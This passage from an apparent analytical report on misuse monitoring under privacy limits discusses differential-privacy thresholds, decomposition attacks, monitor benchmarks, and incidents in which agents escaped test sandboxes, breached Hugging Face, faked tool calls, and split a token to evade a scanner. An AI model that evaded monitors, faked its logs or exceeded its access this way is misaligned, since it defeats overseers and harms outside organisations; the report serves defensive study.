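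A minimum group size alone would not protect users from a dishonest operator. The operator could mix one real upload with 99 invented ones, then subtract the invented ones from the published total. Differential privacy protects the real upload even when all the others are invented. Cheu and colleagues plan to offer minimum group sizes alone only to customers willing to trust the operator.

### What a release threshold hides

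DP costs safety teams most when the harm is rare. Suppose a provider sorts conversations by topic and wants to publish a list of the topics that occur. If one conversation could put a new topic on the list, the topic's appearance would prove that the conversation exists. Urania's method for selecting keywords therefore adds noise to each count and releases only the items whose noisy count exceeds a threshold. When each conversation counts towards one item, the threshold is:

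τ = (1/ε) · ln((e^ε + 2δ − 1) / ((e^ε + 1)δ)), rounded up

With ε = 1 and δ = one in a billion, τ is 20. The method adds Laplace noise between −20 and 20 to a topic's count and releases the topic only if the noisy count is at least 21. The table shows the resulting chance of release.

| Conversations on the topic | Chance that the topic appears |
|---|---|
| 1 | Just under 1 in a billion |
| 5 | 1 in 12 million |
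| 10 | 1 in 82,000 |
| 15 | 0.2% |
| 20 | 27% |
| 21 | 73% |
| 25 | 99.5% |
| 100 | 100% |

Five users who ask for help with the same new kind of attack will almost certainly not show up in the summary, but a hundred always will. Rerunning the procedure to get more favourable noise doesn't solve this, because each run adds to the total ε.

A larger δ lowers the threshold. When δ is one in 100,000, a topic appears in the report if its noisy count is at least 12. But if the data contained a million topics with only one conversation each, about eight of them would appear.

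The threshold rises sharply when a conversation can count towards several items. If each conversation can contribute five keywords, the same formula with the original ε and δ gives a threshold of 102 for the noisy count. A provider can lower the threshold by allowing fewer keywords per conversation, but it would then learn less from each one.

In the Clio example, a sample of a million conversations contained about 20 wrong drug doses. If a model recognised all of them and assigned them to one topic, that topic would have about a 44 percent chance of appearing. With two million conversations, it would almost certainly appear. More data helps when a harm affects a steady share of a provider's traffic, but not when only five people are responsible for it.

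This threshold is no stricter than an ordinary minimum group size. The copy of Clio in the CLIOPATRA study dropped groups of fewer than 50 conversations, so it would also have hidden the 20 wrong doses. Most of the additional loss in Urania comes from noise in the earlier clustering, which can separate related conversations before the system counts them.

### Why the output cannot identify an offender

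Someone trying to catch an offender might test whether a DP report contains signs of a particular person's misuse. Let *f* be the test's false positive rate, the chance of a positive result when that person's data are absent. Let *R* be its recall, the chance of a positive result when they are present. If the unit is one user, the definition of DP applies directly to this test:

R ≤ e^ε · f + δ

With ε = 1 and a false positive rate of 0.1 percent, recall can't exceed about 0.27 percent. This limit applies to every possible test on the report, so a better classifier or more computing power won't change it.

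If 10 of 100,000 accounts belong to misusers, any given account has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being one of them before the test. With ε = 1 and a negligible δ, a positive result can raise that chance to at most about 1 in 3,700, which is too low to justify banning a customer.

Increasing ε would allow a more accurate test but weaken the protection for everyone else. At ε = 5, recall could reach about 15 percent with the same false positive rate. At ε = 8, the formula allows almost perfect detection, including of a nurse who asked about a toxin for legitimate reasons. The procedure adds the same noise for the nurse and a malicious user because it cannot distinguish between them.

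A privacy guarantee for single conversations is weaker for someone who has had many of them, which could make an offender easier to detect. If each conversation has a limit of ε = 1, an offender with 20 conversations has a combined limit of ε = 20. But an innocent user with 20 conversations has the same combined limit, and the report still might not contain enough detail to tell the two apart.

A provider that wants to act against individuals therefore needs other data. For example, a DP report might show a sudden rise in requests for one kind of malware. Authorised staff could then search stored conversations for the accounts responsible, but the DP guarantee would not cover that search. Under zero data retention, the provider would have no text to search, but it could use the report to write new training examples for its inline classifier.

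## Misuse spread over many sessions and accounts

Someone who wants help with a harmful project can split it into parts that look like ordinary work, ask for each part in a separate session, and combine the answers outside the model. Researchers call this a decomposition attack. A stateless check has no record of the earlier sessions, so it can only assess each part on its own.

### Two users that no stateless check can tell apart

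Suppose Mara manages office buildings and Ivo is planning a burglary. On half of her working days, Mara asks a model two questions about alarm systems, and on the other half she asks two about when staff are in a building. Ivo asks one question of each kind every day, in separate sessions, and words them just as Mara would. Over a month, half of each person's requests concern alarms and half concern staff.

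If a classifier flags 2 percent of the alarm questions and 0.4 percent of the staff questions, it flags 1.2 percent of Mara's requests and 1.2 percent of Ivo's. With a lower threshold, it might flag 20 percent and 4 percent of the questions, or 12 percent of each user's requests. Recall equals the false positive rate at every threshold. A larger classifier or better training can't change this, because the two users send the same text.

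The same reasoning gives a limit for any stateless check. Let *f*(x) be the chance that the check flags request *x*, and let P(x) and Q(x) be the shares of Mara's and Ivo's requests that consist of *x*. Then recall *R* and the false positive rate *F* satisfy:

R − F = Σ f(x) · (Q(x) − P(x)) ≤ ½ Σ |Q(x) − P(x)|

The right-hand side measures how much the two mixes of requests differ, and here it is zero. If it were 5 percent, a check with a false positive rate of 0.1 percent could flag at most 5.1 percent of Ivo's requests.

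Ivo asks about alarms unusually often compared with all of a provider's customers, so a check could catch him by flagging every question about alarms. But it would also flag every building manager who asks about alarms for similar work.

A monitor that analyzes a day's requests together can immediately tell Ivo from Mara, because only Ivo asks both kinds of question on the same day. The labels "alarm" and "staff" are enough for this, without the text, but someone has to choose them before the provider discards the requests. If Mara's job led her to ask both kinds of question on one day, even complete transcripts might not distinguish her from Ivo.

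### When one step gives the project away

The limit applies only if every request looks ordinary. At some point Ivo may have to ask how to disable a particular alarm without its owner noticing, and a stateless check needs to catch only that request.

Azarafrooz (2026), in *Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents*, tested how often attackers can avoid such a step. The study used 26 attacks on AI agents, each hidden in about 24 sessions. Claude Sonnet 4.6, reading one session at a time, caught all 26, because each attack had at least one session that openly broke the agent's rules. Claude Opus 4.7 then reworded those sessions, with up to six tries at each and the judge's criticism after every failure.

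The judge flagged 113 of the 629 sessions, and Opus got 90 of those past the judge by rewording them. Afterwards, the judge caught only 14 of the 26 attacks. Rewording failed most often when the request itself was the harmful content, so no cover story fit.

The judge with the original perfect score also raised false alarms on 3 of 14 ordinary harmless scenarios and on 9 of 14 harmless ones that resembled attacks.

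### How much splitting helps an attacker

Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, collected 50 biology questions that well-guarded models refuse and weak models get wrong. They had a small unguarded model split each question into harmless-looking parts, put the parts to a stronger model, and combine the answers. GPT-5 answered 1 percent of the questions correctly when asked directly and 51 percent when the questions were split this way. The best ordinary jailbreak reached 19 percent. The questions are multiple-choice, so some correct answers were lucky guesses.

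Splitting gave the attacker worse answers to less dangerous questions that the strong model would answer anyway, because the small model had to reassemble the answers.

Isak and Dressman (2026, *Magnet*) found that splitting a harmful request across separate sessions succeeded more often than splitting it across messages in one conversation. They tried to obtain a kit for stealing passwords and instructions for an improvised incendiary weapon from nine models, and counted an attempt as successful if it produced at least half of the items on a checklist. The success rate was 18.7 percent when all parts came in one prompt, 26 percent over several turns of one conversation, and 37.4 percent in separate sessions. Splitting made no meaningful difference for two of the models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4.

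The method also works for agents. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, used a freely available model, gpt-oss-120b, to plan hacking exercises and assign small tasks to agents running GPT-5.2. The planner solved none of the exercises alone but 37 to 40 percent with the agents, none of which saw the whole objective.

### What a monitor gains from memory

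Monitors can get some of the benefit of memory without storing data, because customers' software usually resends the earlier turns of a conversation. Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026) measured this benefit in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, using 582 harmful agent tasks and 583 harmless ones. Each harmful task came from the 2025 dataset DecomposedHarm and consisted of 3 to 13 harmless-looking requests in one conversation.

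The table compares their results with those of three studies that looked beyond a single conversation. The false alarm rates for Isak and Dressman are calculated from their other figures, assuming that half of their 336 test scenarios were attacks. The rows for Azarafrooz show the results after rewording.

| Study | What the monitor could use | Attacks caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pramod and colleagues | The agent's latest message | 78% | Up to 10% |
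| | The whole conversation | 96% | Up to 10% |
| Isak and Dressman | One session at a time | 45% | 2% |
| | The 20 most suspicious messages from all sessions | 72% | 4% |
| | A list of what the user had obtained, without text | 75% | 4% |
| Azarafrooz | One session at a time | 14 of 26 | 12 of 28 |
| | All sessions at once | 13 of 26 | 7 of 28 |
| | The 50 highest-ranked messages | 19 of 26 | 3 of 28 |
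| Brown and colleagues (2026) | One agent's context | 75% | 2.7% |
| | Related contexts from other accounts | 81–87% | 2.4–3.1% |

Memory helped in every study, but most of these false alarm rates are far too high for live traffic. Even 2 percent is 40 times the 0.05 percent refusal rate that Anthropic measured for its weapons classifiers.

The monitor that read whole conversations also tended to react too soon. Pramod and colleagues found that its first alarm came between the agent's first harmful act and the completion of the attack in only 17 percent of the harmful conversations, compared with 33 percent for the monitor that read single messages. Most of the other alarms came earlier, often during preparation that did no harm by itself. An early alarm still stops an attack, but a monitor that flags preparation will also interrupt people with no harmful intent. Instructing the monitor to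 assess the agent's latest action instead of the user's intentions raised the share of well-timed alarms to 43 percent and hardly changed recall.

In Azarafrooz's test, a model that read all the sessions at once did no better than a judge that read them one at a time. The sessions fitted easily into the model's context window, so missing text can't explain the result. The model caught five attacks that the session-by-session judge had missed, but it missed six that the judge had caught, apparently because the few suspicious sessions were hard to pick out among the harmless ones. A program that first selected 50 messages did better. The test covered only 26 attacks and one family of models, so the exact ranking is uncertain, but it shows that a provider can have all the text and still miss an attack.

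An attacker can hide harmful requests from a monitor by adding harmless ones. In their 2025 benchmark, Brown and colleagues first tried a monitor that read each user's most recent requests, up to about 100. Harmless requests soon pushed the harmful ones out of that window. The researchers then kept each user's 30 most suspicious prompts, however old, and had a language model judge them together.

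They measured the result as an AUC, where random guessing scores 0.5. Memory raised the AUC from 0.71 to 0.86 for Llama 3 70B, a mid-sized open model, but only from 0.76 to 0.79 for a smaller classifier they trained on this kind of attack. In both cases, filler still caused many more false alarms.

Without that training, the smaller classifier scored 0.60 on single prompts, a little better than guessing, so the split questions were slightly distinguishable from ordinary ones. The harmless prompts in this test were parts of less dangerous questions on similar subjects, which made them a fair stand-in for a legitimate researcher's work.

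### Memory without text

The list in the test by Isak and Dressman matters most for zero data retention (ZDR). Experts first break each kind of attack into components. After each session, a language model reads the answers the user received and marks which components they contained. The marks from session *j* form a row of ones and zeros, *v*ⱼ, and the system combines the rows:

V = v₁ OR v₂ OR … OR vₙ

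A component stays marked once the user has obtained it, and repeated or harmless sessions add no new marks. The system raises an alarm when *V* contains a large enough share of the components for one attack.

The list caught 75 percent of attacks without holding any text between sessions, compared with 72 percent for the monitor that kept actual messages. The test included about 168 attacks, so that difference is too small to matter. Isak and Dressman did not design or test the list for ZDR, but a provider could in principle mark the components while a request is still in memory and then discard the text.

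The list, like a count of flags, needs a time limit, because harmless users also accumulate components over time. Suppose an attack has six components, the alarm goes off at three, and each ordinary session has a 0.1 percent chance of containing any given component. If these chances are independent, about 1.4 percent of ordinary users will set off the alarm within 100 sessions and 86 percent within 1,000.

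False alarms would be a problem even at the rate measured in the test. If 10 of 100,000 accounts belong to misusers, the system would catch seven or eight of them and raise about 3,600 false alarms. The system also detects only attacks that the experts have already described.

### Following a project across accounts

All the account-level monitors fail if the attacker uses a new account for each part. The 2026 study by Brown and colleagues addresses this by grouping similar requests from different accounts. An ordinary monitor first scores how suspicious each request is. The system then turns the request and its context into an embedding and compares it with the average embedding of each existing group. It adds the request to the nearest group, or starts a new one if none is close. When a group has collected enough suspicious requests, a language model reads the most suspicious ones together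 and decides whether they belong to one attack.

The system is fast enough for live use because it compares each request with a limited number of group averages instead of with every earlier request. About 99 percent of requests had almost no extra delay.

An ordinary monitor caught nearly all attacks split within one conversation, but only about 20 percent of those split across accounts. Its rate in the table is higher, at 75 percent, probably because an attack in that test counted as caught if the monitor stopped any one part. The group-based monitor caught 6 to 12 percentage points more than the ordinary monitor.

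The table's figures come from traffic with ten harmless conversations for each harmful one. When the ratio was 100 to one, the group-based monitor caught 66 percent of attacks and the ordinary one 55 percent, each with false alarms on about 1.5 percent of harmless conversations. Real traffic contains a much smaller share of misuse, and the study doesn't show how much of the group-based monitor's advantage would remain. In a million harmless conversations, that false alarm rate would mean about 15,000 wrongful refusals.

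Six testers with full knowledge of the system spent two months trying to defeat it. They found that changing file names and vocabulary could scatter one attack across several groups, so the researchers changed the system to check several nearby groups for each request. People who try to jailbreak a model often reuse variations of the same prompt under new accounts, and the grouping unexpectedly exposed them too.

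The system stores embeddings and suspicious text from many customers in one place, which is just what ZDR customers want to avoid.

### What the disclosed cases reveal

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations that the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. The table shows six of them. Anthropic doesn't give the number of requests for any of these.

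| Operation | Accounts or keys | Scale | Duration | First alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Espionage that Anthropic links to Russia | Not stated | More than 20 organisations targeted | Not stated | Not stated |
| Data theft by suspected affiliates of the criminal group ShinyHunters | Several accounts and stolen keys, number not stated | One theft reached about 200 customers of a software company | About three weeks on one stolen key | Not stated |
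| Espionage by a Chinese-speaking group | Several accounts, number not stated | About 50 organisations targeted | Not stated | Not stated |
| Attacks on AI companies by a Russian-speaking criminal | Stolen keys, number not stated | About 30 companies in the main campaign | About four days for that campaign | Not stated |
| Attacks on European political groups by one activist | Stolen keys, number not stated | 42 targets, at least 14 of them breached | A month | Not stated |
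| Russian propaganda in the Central African Republic | One account | Daily radio and online content | Not stated | A tip from outside investigators |

Most of these operations included openly harmful steps, so they don't show that the misuse was undetectable from single requests. The Russian espionage group, for example, used Claude to alter its malware whenever security products recognised it, and to run commands on victims' systems. An inline classifier could in principle have detected such a request without seeing any others. It may have done so and produced the first alert, or it may have missed a disguised request.

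A propaganda business in France is closer to the example of Mara and Ivo. It used one account to have Claude write or rewrite articles for about 70 fake news sites, which published at least 8,913 pieces in about 20 languages. A request to rewrite a news story is ordinary, but the operation sometimes rewrote the same story with opposite political slants for different audiences, which made it easier to recognise from several requests together.

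The activist spread requests over several existing accounts without opening new ones. A program searched public software packages for other companies' API keys, checked which keys worked, and rotated requests among them so that the requests blended in with the owners' traffic. Rotating requests also keeps the number of flags on each owner's account low.

The attackers behind the espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025 also split up their work. According to Brown and colleagues, they targeted about 30 victims and used separate software to divide the work into small tasks that looked like routine security checks. Azarafrooz adds that an AI agent carried out 80 to 90 percent of the intrusion after the attackers persuaded it that it was doing authorised testing. Anthropic identified the campaign by piecing together evidence from separate sessions, so it needed some record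 of the earlier ones, though not necessarily their full text.

Distillation, which means training one model on another's answers, shows the limit of stateless monitoring more clearly than any of these attacks. A single request can be ordinary, and the harm to the provider comes from the number of answers someone collects. Anthropic's September report lists distillation among seven kinds of misuse, and the only case that involved the company's most capable models was a distillation case.

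If a company collected ten million answers in 30 days through 5,000 accounts, each account would send about 67 requests a day, no more than a busy programmer might. The provider would have to notice that the accounts belong together, for instance because they share payment cards or start and stop at the same times. ZDR doesn't remove that information, but it does remove the stored text, which could also help link the accounts if their requests followed a common template.

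### Does catching this misuse require stored text?

Anthropic argues that it must keep prompts and outputs for a time because some attacks become visible only across many requests. It is right about those attacks, as Mara and Ivo show, but its conclusion doesn't follow, because a provider can keep some information about earlier requests without keeping the requests themselves.

Counting flags is the simplest form of such memory, and the 2025 benchmark by Brown and colleagues allows a rough estimate of how well it works. If the scores of harmful and harmless prompts follow bell curves of equal width, a classifier with an AUC of 0.76 flags about 9 percent of a split project's requests at a false positive rate of 1 percent. An alarm at six flags in 100 requests would then be set off by about 91 percent of attackers and 0.05 percent of people asking similar questions for good reasons. With an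 AUC of 0.60, it would catch only about 4 percent of attackers. Short projects are also hard to detect this way. The attack in the benchmark used at most 12 requests for each question. Even with an AUC of 0.76, an alarm at two flags in 12 would be set off by only about 30 percent of attackers, along with 0.6 percent of the others.

Payment and identity data can connect accounts that one person has opened. Isak and Dressman suggest linking accounts by payment method, device characteristics and internet address, which are harder to change than a user ID. But Anthropic reports that people running influence operations used foreign phone numbers, rotated accounts and went through services that hid their internet addresses. These links also don't help much when an attacker uses stolen API keys, because the payment details belong to an honest company.

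The owner of a stolen key can cancel it, but owners don't always do so quickly. The activist used stolen keys for a month, and the ShinyHunters affiliates used one for about three weeks. Anthropic doesn't report whether the owners received any warning. If the stolen key belongs to a ZDR customer, ZDR also covers the thief's use of it, so the provider keeps no text from that use unless an exception applies.

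Outside reports can reveal misuse without any monitoring by the provider. Anthropic found the propaganda operation in the Central African Republic after a tip from investigators who follow the Wagner Group, a Russian mercenary organisation. Such tips usually come after others have noticed an operation, so some of the damage has already happened. A tip that identifies an account is enough to ban it, but the provider needs other records to find the same person's remaining accounts.

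None of these alternatives lets a provider search past requests for a new pattern or read the text that triggered an alarm. Anthropic's case studies depend on reading such text. They describe, for example, how the propagandist in the Central African Republic had Claude score radio staff on their political loyalty and reworded the criteria when Claude objected. Verdict records could have drawn attention to the account, but they could not have shown what the propagandist asked for or how the wording changed.

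These cases don't show how often text is necessary, because they include only misuse that someone caught. Anthropic also picked the most notable and novel cases, and says they aren't typical. Suppose half of all serious misuse consists entirely of ordinary-looking requests, and a provider catches 5 percent of that half and 90 percent of the rest. Then only about one in 19 disclosed cases would consist entirely of ordinary-looking requests, and a reader might conclude that such misuse is rare.

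The way cases are selected can also make stored text look more necessary than it is, because investigators who work mainly from retained conversations will mostly find cases that those conversations reveal. Anthropic found no hacking on its Mythos-class models, but these have both stronger classifiers and a retention rule, so it's unclear which safeguard mattered. It would help if Anthropic published what first alerted it to each case and whether any of the accounts had zero data retention.

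## Rare failures of AI agents

An AI agent can do damage that nobody asked for. An agent told to tidy up a folder of test files might, in one run out of a million, also delete a live database. Such failures are harder to find than misuse for several reasons. The request is harmless, so a classifier that reads prompts has nothing to flag. No account builds up a suspicious record, because the next failure will probably happen to a different customer. The failure also may not fit any category the provider has thought of.

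Some of the evidence also lies outside the provider's traffic. The model's commands and any results the customer's software sends back pass through the provider's servers, but a program the agent starts on another machine can keep running without further requests to the model. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. They left a script on its servers that fetched new commands every five seconds, and OpenAI could not determine from its logs alone everything the script did there.

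A customer whose agent has failed is normally a victim and has good reason to help the provider, unlike a customer who is misusing the model.

### How many runs it takes to find one failure

If each run fails independently with probability *p*, the chance of at least one failure in *n* runs is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ ≈ 1 − e^(−np)

If a rare failure occurs with probability *p* in each run, the chance of it appearing at least once in *n* runs reaches 95 percent when *np* is about 3. For a failure that occurs in one run in a million, that means about 3 million runs. A monitor that detects half of such failures needs about 6 million runs for the same chance of catching one.

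In those 6 million runs, the monitor will correctly flag three on average and, at a false positive rate of 0.01 percent, wrongly flag about 600. A reviewer who spends ten minutes on each transcript could check all 603 in about 100 hours. Without transcripts, the provider has only labels such as "data deletion" and cannot pick out the three real failures.

Finding a pattern takes even more traffic. For a 95 percent chance of catching at least three failures, the same monitor needs 12.6 million runs, which produce about 1,260 false flags. If an update doubled the failure rate, the average number of correct flags in 6 million runs would rise from three to six. Nobody would notice the increase, because the number of false flags varies by about 24 by chance.

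These figures are based on one verdict per run. If the monitor instead judges each action separately and a run has 200 actions, a false positive rate of 0.01 percent per action results in false flags on about 2 percent of runs, or about 119,000 of the 6 million.

Testing before release can't rule out rare failures. If a developer tests 10,000 runs and finds no failures, the true rate could be as high as one in 3,300, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. At that rate, a service with 10 million runs a day would have about 3,000 failures a day.

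That service would reach 3 million runs in about seven hours, while a customer with 10,000 runs a day would need 300 days. Under zero data retention (ZDR), the provider therefore handles enough runs but doesn't keep their text. Customers may have the text of their own runs, but each may have too few runs.

Summaries of groups of conversations can miss rare failures, because any minimum group size above one hides a single failure, however serious it is. A minimum of 50, as in the copy of Clio that researchers attacked, would hide a one-in-a-million failure until about 50 million runs had occurred, even if every case fell in the same group. Release thresholds for differential privacy have a similar effect.

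### The Hugging Face intrusion

The formula assumes that one agent's failure doesn't affect the others, which was not true in the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) describes a test called ExploitGym, which measures how well models exploit software vulnerabilities. OpenAI ran it on GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model, with their usual safeguards against hacking switched off. The agents had no direct internet access, but they could fetch software packages through an internal service called Artifactory. They found ways to use this service to reach the internet and leave messages for one another.

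OpenAI asked researchers from METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risks, to examine what the agents did. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that one agent set up the main message board on 8 July, and more than 50 others joined within hours. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had used the board and about 700 had taken part in the attack on Hugging Face to find information that would help them cheat on the test. Testing the agents one at a time would have badly underestimated this risk.

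The intrusion lasted from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and OpenAI got in touch the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. On 19 July, a security tool at OpenAI flagged unusual activity connected with Artifactory. Staff investigated and found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files. When they contacted Hugging Face on 20 July, it had already replaced two of those credentials after the attack. OpenAI therefore took nine days from the start of the intrusion to connect it to its own agents.

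OpenAI had seen signs much earlier. Around 26 May, one of its teams saw an agent using an improvised message board and gaining internet access it wasn't supposed to have. On 27 June, an alert about network scanning led responders to the agents' activity, but the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test. On 5 July, after Artifactory had crashed, staff discovered that agents had taken control of it. Staff rebuilt it, and hacking tests resumed two days later. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) emphasised that OpenAI had failed to act on these signs. A more sensitive monitor would have been little use on 27 June, because the existing one had already led responders to the activity and people misjudged it.

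Stored records made it possible to reconstruct the attack. Wijk and colleagues used about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' reasoning, and 1.2 million entries from the message board. Hugging Face also reconstructed about 17,600 actions, according to a passage quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026). It combined its platform logs with logs from an outside code sandbox that the agents had used.

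OpenAI first gave the researchers about 285 transcripts, which it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. It later searched for the name of the folder that served as the message board and found 1,196 transcripts. Nobody could have known to search for that name before the attack, and verdict records would not have contained it.

Even among these records, most transcripts lacked a small part of the agent's activity. In about 7 percent, agents had successfully faked some tool calls, so the transcript showed a different command from the one that ran. Wijk and colleagues found only small, obvious experiments with such faking. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its monitors read, which is hard to reconcile with the researchers' finding of faked tool calls.

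Keeping the transcripts made an investigation possible, but many were millions of tokens long, and people could check only a small part of the text. The researchers therefore relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse them and used about $400,000 worth of computing credits in six days. They warn that the model made errors and may have described the agents' behaviour too charitably.

### Anthropic's three incidents and the Medicare portal

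OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July led Anthropic to search its own tests. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, reported that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic had reviewed 141,006 runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. The incidents involved six of these runs, according to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler.

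The State of AI reported that the earliest incidents dated from April and that two of the three organisations had not noticed them. The oldest cases therefore went unnoticed for about three months, until a competitor's announcement. Logged transcripts allowed Anthropic to find the six runs so long afterwards.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that an outside company's test environment had mistakenly allowed internet access. The models had been told they had none, which may have led them to question whether the systems they found were real. Anthropic had monitored some high-risk tests in real time, but it generally ran automated reviews on only a sample of transcripts afterwards. A 10 percent sample of the 141,006 runs would have had a 53 percent chance of missing all six.

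Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500. These were hacking tests with the usual safeguards reduced, so the rate is not an estimate of how often Claude breaks into systems for ordinary customers. It is uncertain even for similar tests, because the six runs came from only three incidents.

In June, OpenAI's agents also accessed a portal of Medicare, the US public health insurance programme for older people, and OpenAI learned of it in August. A 30-day retention window would have expired before the discovery, as it would have for Anthropic's April incidents. At Hugging Face, the same window would have covered the intrusion but not the warning signs from May. For rare failures, the retention window has to be long enough for someone to realise that they should look for them.

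The Decoder reports that METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against users' intentions, escaped test environments or faked results. METR wants companies to track such incidents systematically and let independent researchers lead or review investigations of the worst ones. Monitors can use a catalogue like this to learn what to look for, but they can't tell from it how common the failures are unless companies also publish how many runs they examined.

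### Monitoring a whole sequence of actions

Each step an agent takes can look acceptable even when the overall result isn't. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) gives an example from a model built to work for days at a time. The model tried to recover other systems' private solutions to a problem, but a scanner blocked it after detecting an authentication token, a kind of password. The model then split the token into two disguised fragments that its program joined at runtime, so the scanner never found the complete token.

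OpenAI paused internal use of the model because of incidents like this and built a monitor that reads the model's whole sequence of actions. If the monitor finds signs that the model is getting around a restriction, it can pause the session and alert the user, who decides whether to continue.

To test the monitor, OpenAI recreated a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught "considerably more" of the unwanted actions, though OpenAI gives no recall figure. It judged all the missed actions to be of low severity. One was a command that would have stopped every process the model had permission to stop, but it timed out before running. The timeout was luck, so this case is weak evidence of how serious the monitor's next miss might be.

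After the Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI also expanded its monitoring of models' reasoning, the text a model writes for itself before it acts. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) had found that monitoring reasoning can be far more effective than monitoring actions and outputs alone. The company had previously concentrated on staff use of coding agents and now aims to cover every task in which a model can use tools. The most serious alerts page staff at any hour. If staff can't confirm within 30 minutes that an alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity.

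OpenAI says its current system would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is plausible, since the agents discussed their plans openly. But OpenAI made the claim after studying the incident and improving its detection of the same behaviour, so it doesn't show how the system would handle an unfamiliar failure. The 30-minute rule may matter more, because it requires staff to pause in a case like the one on 27 June unless they can rule out a problem.

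Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) describes how the company monitored staff use of its agents in April, after the actions had taken place. One monitor read only the model's reasoning and output. It covered all traffic from the most common agent software for most internal users and flagged 1.2 percent of it. A second monitor also read the prompt, which includes the earlier steps. It examined everything the first monitor had flagged, plus a quarter of the exchanges in which those agents used tools to act.

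If an agent misbehaves over ten exchanges, there is a 94 percent chance that at least one of them falls into that quarter. For a single destructive command, the chance is only 25 percent, unless the first monitor flags it. The table shows how often the monitor that read prompts flagged exchanges in various test sets.

| Test material | Share flagged |
|---|---|
| Synthetic transcripts of dangerous or scheming behaviour | 100% |
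| Agents attempting a hidden harmful task, with their reasoning visible | 97% |
| Real internal transcripts of reckless or insecure behaviour | 5 of 7 |
| Hard cases from a monitoring benchmark | 87% |
| The same cases after 200,000 tokens of harmless text | 63% |
| The same cases with 200,000 harmless tokens before and after | 32% |
| The best evasion strategy found by a METR tester | About 0% |
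| Ordinary internal traffic | 1% |

The seven real transcripts are the closest match to accidental failures, but seven is too few to measure recall well. Catching five of them is consistent with a true recall anywhere from about 29 to 96 percent. The near-zero result matters less for accidents because it required someone to look for a way around the monitor.

Long transcripts reduced recall in the benchmark, though not in every test. On Anthropic's own examples, the monitor caught 87 percent even after 400,000 tokens of harmless text. Anthropic notes that harmless text after the bad action is less of a problem in practice, because the monitor runs many times during a transcript. It can therefore check an action soon after it happens.

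A further stage discarded 95 percent of that monitor's flags, then summarised and ranked the rest so that about 30 summaries a week reached a researcher. Anthropic tested this stage by adding five staged attacks to one day's traffic, and four reached the researcher. Multiplying that four-fifths by the five-sevenths from the table gives an overall recall of 57 percent, close to the 50 percent in the earlier example. This estimate is very rough because it is based on only 12 transcripts. A 1 percent flag rate followed by a 95 percent cut leaves 0.05 percent of traffic before the ranking, five times the false positive rate in the earlier example.

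Claude Mythos Preview twice deleted large numbers of computing jobs by mistake. The first stage flagged both incidents, but neither reached a researcher, probably because the later stage ranked other kinds of risk higher. Changing the ranking would have helped only if someone had realised that accidental deletion was worth looking for.

At the time, this system did not cover model training or most evaluations, which had separate or more limited monitoring. After the July incidents, Anthropic extended its offline monitoring to most other internal use of its most advanced agents. It also built a classifier that runs during tests and stops an agent that tries to break out or unexpectedly gains internet access. Anthropic's announcement did not include recall figures for that classifier.

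### When the agent works for a ZDR customer

Companies can usually log everything in their own tests, so in July Anthropic could search runs from April. When a customer runs an agent on its own machines under zero data retention (ZDR), the provider has no such logs to search. Production safeguards are also normally on, which should make failures rarer but means finding one takes more runs.

A monitor can read a sequence of actions without storing it, as long as the customer's software resends the full history. It can also read the model's new reasoning, because the provider's servers generate it.

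Pausing the session and asking the user whether the agent had permission works well under zero data retention, because the user knows the answer and the provider doesn't need to keep the text to get it. This works less well for an agent that runs overnight with nobody watching, since pausing it may leave a job half finished and letting it continue may allow the damage to spread.

The provider can instead send the customer an alert with the request ID, so that the customer can check its own logs. Suppose the 603 flags from the earlier example go to 603 different customers. Three customers will find a real failure, and the other 600 will find nothing wrong. If each customer has a 10 percent chance of reporting back, there is a 73 percent chance that the provider hears about none of the three failures.

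Customers also report failures that no monitor has flagged. Anthropic says its staff often learn of strange behaviour in released models through thumbs-down ratings, emails and social media. People are likely to report a deleted database, but less likely to report an agent that used a password without permission to complete its task, because the result looks like a success. Victims can't be relied on to report failures either, since two of the three organisations in Anthropic's incidents had not noticed a break-in.

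A provider could try to reproduce a reported failure by running the same task many times on its own servers. If the failure occurs once in a million runs under ordinary conditions, the provider will probably need the customer's files, tools and exact instructions to reproduce it. With those, the provider may find that the failure occurs far more often on that task.

### Forecasting rare behaviour from smaller samples

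A developer can also try to estimate how often a failure will occur before anyone has observed it. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) starts from the fact that some prompts are much more likely than others to produce a bad response. It defines a prompt's elicitation probability, *p*, as the chance that the prompt produces such a response. For a specific output, a developer can calculate *p* from the probabilities the model assigns to each token, without waiting for the output to occur.

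The more prompts a developer tests, the higher the largest *p* tends to be. Jones and colleagues convert each probability into a score:

ψ = −ln(−ln p)

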